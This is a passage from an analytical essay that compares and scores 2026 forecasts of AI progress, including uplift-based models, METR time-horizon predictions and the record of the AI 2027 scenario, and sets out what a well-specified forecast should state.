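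months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the current uplift (*u*), 20 for the uplift of an Automated Coder (*U*) and five months for the doubling time of *u* − 1 (*d*). The ratio of *U* − 1 to *u* − 1 is 19, or 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and give a forecast of May 2028.

The same update gives a range of plausible values for each input. METR's second developer trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while answers to an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. In the full model, an Automated Coder has an uplift of 32. The growth in Anthropic's survey answers suggests a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after correcting for one unusually strong model. The table changes one input at a time.

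| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | May 2030 |

Changing the estimate of current uplift moves the forecast date most, by more than two and a half years. The model extrapolates only the part of uplift above 1, which is 0.04 at one end of the range and 3 at the other, a 75-fold difference, or more than six doublings. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore improve this forecast more than a better estimate of the trend. In time-horizon forecasts, an error in the rate usually matters more than an error in the current level.

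Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues call a somewhat encouraging sign. I would be cautious about that agreement even if all the inputs were measured, and several are judgements. For example, Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who felt growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

The three authors also disagree, even though they use the same model. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

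### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the milestone would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

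METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason. METR's estimates imply that progress was twice as fast as before and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is also a bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as people.

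Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
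| Keep only runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and more than one uses staff surveys. The last method keeps only runs that reach 1.7 by November, which are rare and are the model's most extreme. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and 2026 was an unusual year, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

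Case evidence also counts against the February date. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That's hard to reconcile with METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, or with the agents' poor choice of experiments in the shadow evaluations. The agents' initial ideas were better, so their taste may be uneven, but the cases still favour the later dates in the table.

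The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. If AI's share is held at 80%, the factor would be between 1.2 and 2.1 across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. If progress doubled but AI caused only half of the extra speed, the factor would be 1.3. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would have been little surprise.

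Other forecasters read the same report differently. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence. A large part of the November shift therefore rests on one report that outsiders can't check.

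### Forecasts of time horizons

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are the easiest to score because they give a number and a date. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. About three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

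Her January median implied that horizons would double about every six months, and her revised guess implied about every three. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, reached in September, was already at her original 80th percentile. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 85 hours by the end of December. The January forecast was clearly too low. The revised one may be slightly too high, but the intervals are so wide that METR may not be able to tell 85 hours from 100.

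A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast an 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. By May the reported figure was already 3 hours 6 minutes. If it doubled every 4.2 months, the rate estimated by the UK AI Security Institute, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of December, three times the panel's forecast. Naam's rule for converting index scores gives a similar figure of about nine hours for the best models of autumn 2026.

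Both forecasts missed because they assumed the wrong slope. The forecasters were predicting METR's benchmark itself, so whether its tasks resemble real work did not affect their accuracy. Extending the trend from 2019 was the wrong choice, though it was defensible in January, when the case for a lasting acceleration rested on less than two years of data.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, started from the faster trend, which it put at about tenfold growth a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable fraction of their computing power on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share quickly. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though the prediction also covers 2027.

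### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario containing many predictions, though not quite a forecast. It describes, month by month, how AI might go from useful assistants in 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and that they gave up some plausibility for detail.

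In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing how fast each measured quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. It found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, so the group preferred to average over categories.

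The scenario's accuracy varied widely by category. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Faulty problems in the benchmark may limit the score a model can legitimately reach to below 85%, but the models of 2025 were still well short of that limit.

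The uplift to AI software research and development as a whole, which is smaller than the uplift to coding alone, scored worst, at 17%. This was mainly because the authors had assumed too high an uplift for early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. One of them commented on Second Thoughts that they had changed their minds more about the level of uplift than about its rate of growth. Benchmark scores could not have revealed the error, because it concerned AI's effect on real work.

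The time-horizon forecast graded well after one year but now looks much too fast. The forecasters found that 80% horizons had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model. (The figure was 0.66 against the curve they had originally published, which contained a graphing error.) But the same trajectory reaches 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Getting there from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would have required eight doublings in 13 months. If the best 80% horizon is now about nine hours, the trajectory is 13 times too high, and at 3.6 months per doubling, actual progress is more than a year behind it. An accelerating curve and a steady exponential look almost alike early on, so a good grade after one year was little evidence for the acceleration.

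The overall grade has changed too. The scenario places the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. In November, they calculated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

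The measure that scored worst in early 2026 was ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule by the end of the year. AI probably became much more useful to researchers in those months. But the evidence also changed, from trials and surveys of programmers to an estimate based on one company's benchmark scores, and the two may not measure the same thing. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records and concludes that progress is behind the scenario, whose task lengths are more than 100 times too long by those records. Progress can therefore look well ahead of *AI 2027* or far behind it, depending on the measure.

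### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January: 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in September | slope too shallow |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | about nine hours, inferred from index scores | slope too shallow |
| *AI 2027* trajectory: 80% horizon of 120 hours by the end of 2026 | about nine hours, inferred from index scores | slope too steep |
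| *AI 2027*: uplift to AI software research and development in 2025 | 17% of the predicted pace | level on real work too high |
| Kokotajlo's model, August: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold effect by November | about 1.7, with a wide range | effect on real research too low, if METR is right |

Forecasters misjudged the trend's slope in both directions, which suggests that they had no common bias about it. Their errors about real work were larger and took longer to discover, because nobody regularly measured uplift or research speed before 2026.

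Forecasts of the major milestones can't be scored yet, since none has a confirmed date, but the milestones cause much of the disagreement among forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But a person can also expect fast gains and a late date, by believing that benchmarks are weak evidence about the milestone. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two forecasters who differ in this way could agree on every benchmark score for years, so new results on METR's chart would not settle their dispute.

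Changing milestones also makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's headline milestone was the Automated Coder in August and the Superhuman AI Researcher in November. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, taking over both the ideas and the implementation. With a few weeks left in the year, OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas, so this will almost certainly resolve as "no". A 10% forecast should usually resolve that way, so this one outcome is not evidence for or against the number.

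The direction of the updates is another test. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next update. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 to November 2027, and the November update moved his dates earlier again. Zvi suspects that many people in November were making updates they should have made months before. He may be right, but three moves in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time, and the group's dates had moved later during 2025.

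### What a combined forecast should state

Many of these disputes would be shorter if forecasters stated what they were predicting. The most important detail is the population of tasks, because agents in early 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite and perhaps over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The success rate matters almost as much.

The forecast should also specify the elicitation, including the budget, because The Decoder notes that agents can be better value on small budgets and people on large ones. Budgets vary widely in practice. OpenAI reports that the top 10% of its researchers by agent use used at least $23,000 worth of agent work a day in October, nearly ten times the median.

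If the slope comes from a benchmark, the forecaster has to state how large a gap they assume between the benchmark and real work, whose hours they measure it in, and whether it stays constant. Without those details, a reader can't tell a forecast of slow progress from a forecast of fast progress with a long delay. The forecaster should also name a result that would prove the forecast wrong, and say whether a deliberate slowdown would void the forecast, as it would the AI Futures Project's dates.

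OpenAI's records are detailed enough to write such a forecast now. It could cover the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents under their usual budgets, counting a task as a success if the agent finishes it without human help. The forecast needs no adjustment for a gap between benchmarks and real work, because these tasks are already real work. In October 2026 the success rate on them was 35%, and the 50% horizon was about 133 minutes. If that horizon doubles every five months and the slope of the success curve stays the same, the horizon will be about 12 hours in October 2027 and the success rate will be 62%. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figures will be 22 hours and 71%.

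A success rate below 50% in October 2027 would count against both versions, because it would mean the horizon had taken longer than about nine months to double. To rule out harder tasks as the cause, OpenAI could run the new agents on a sample of the October 2026 tasks.
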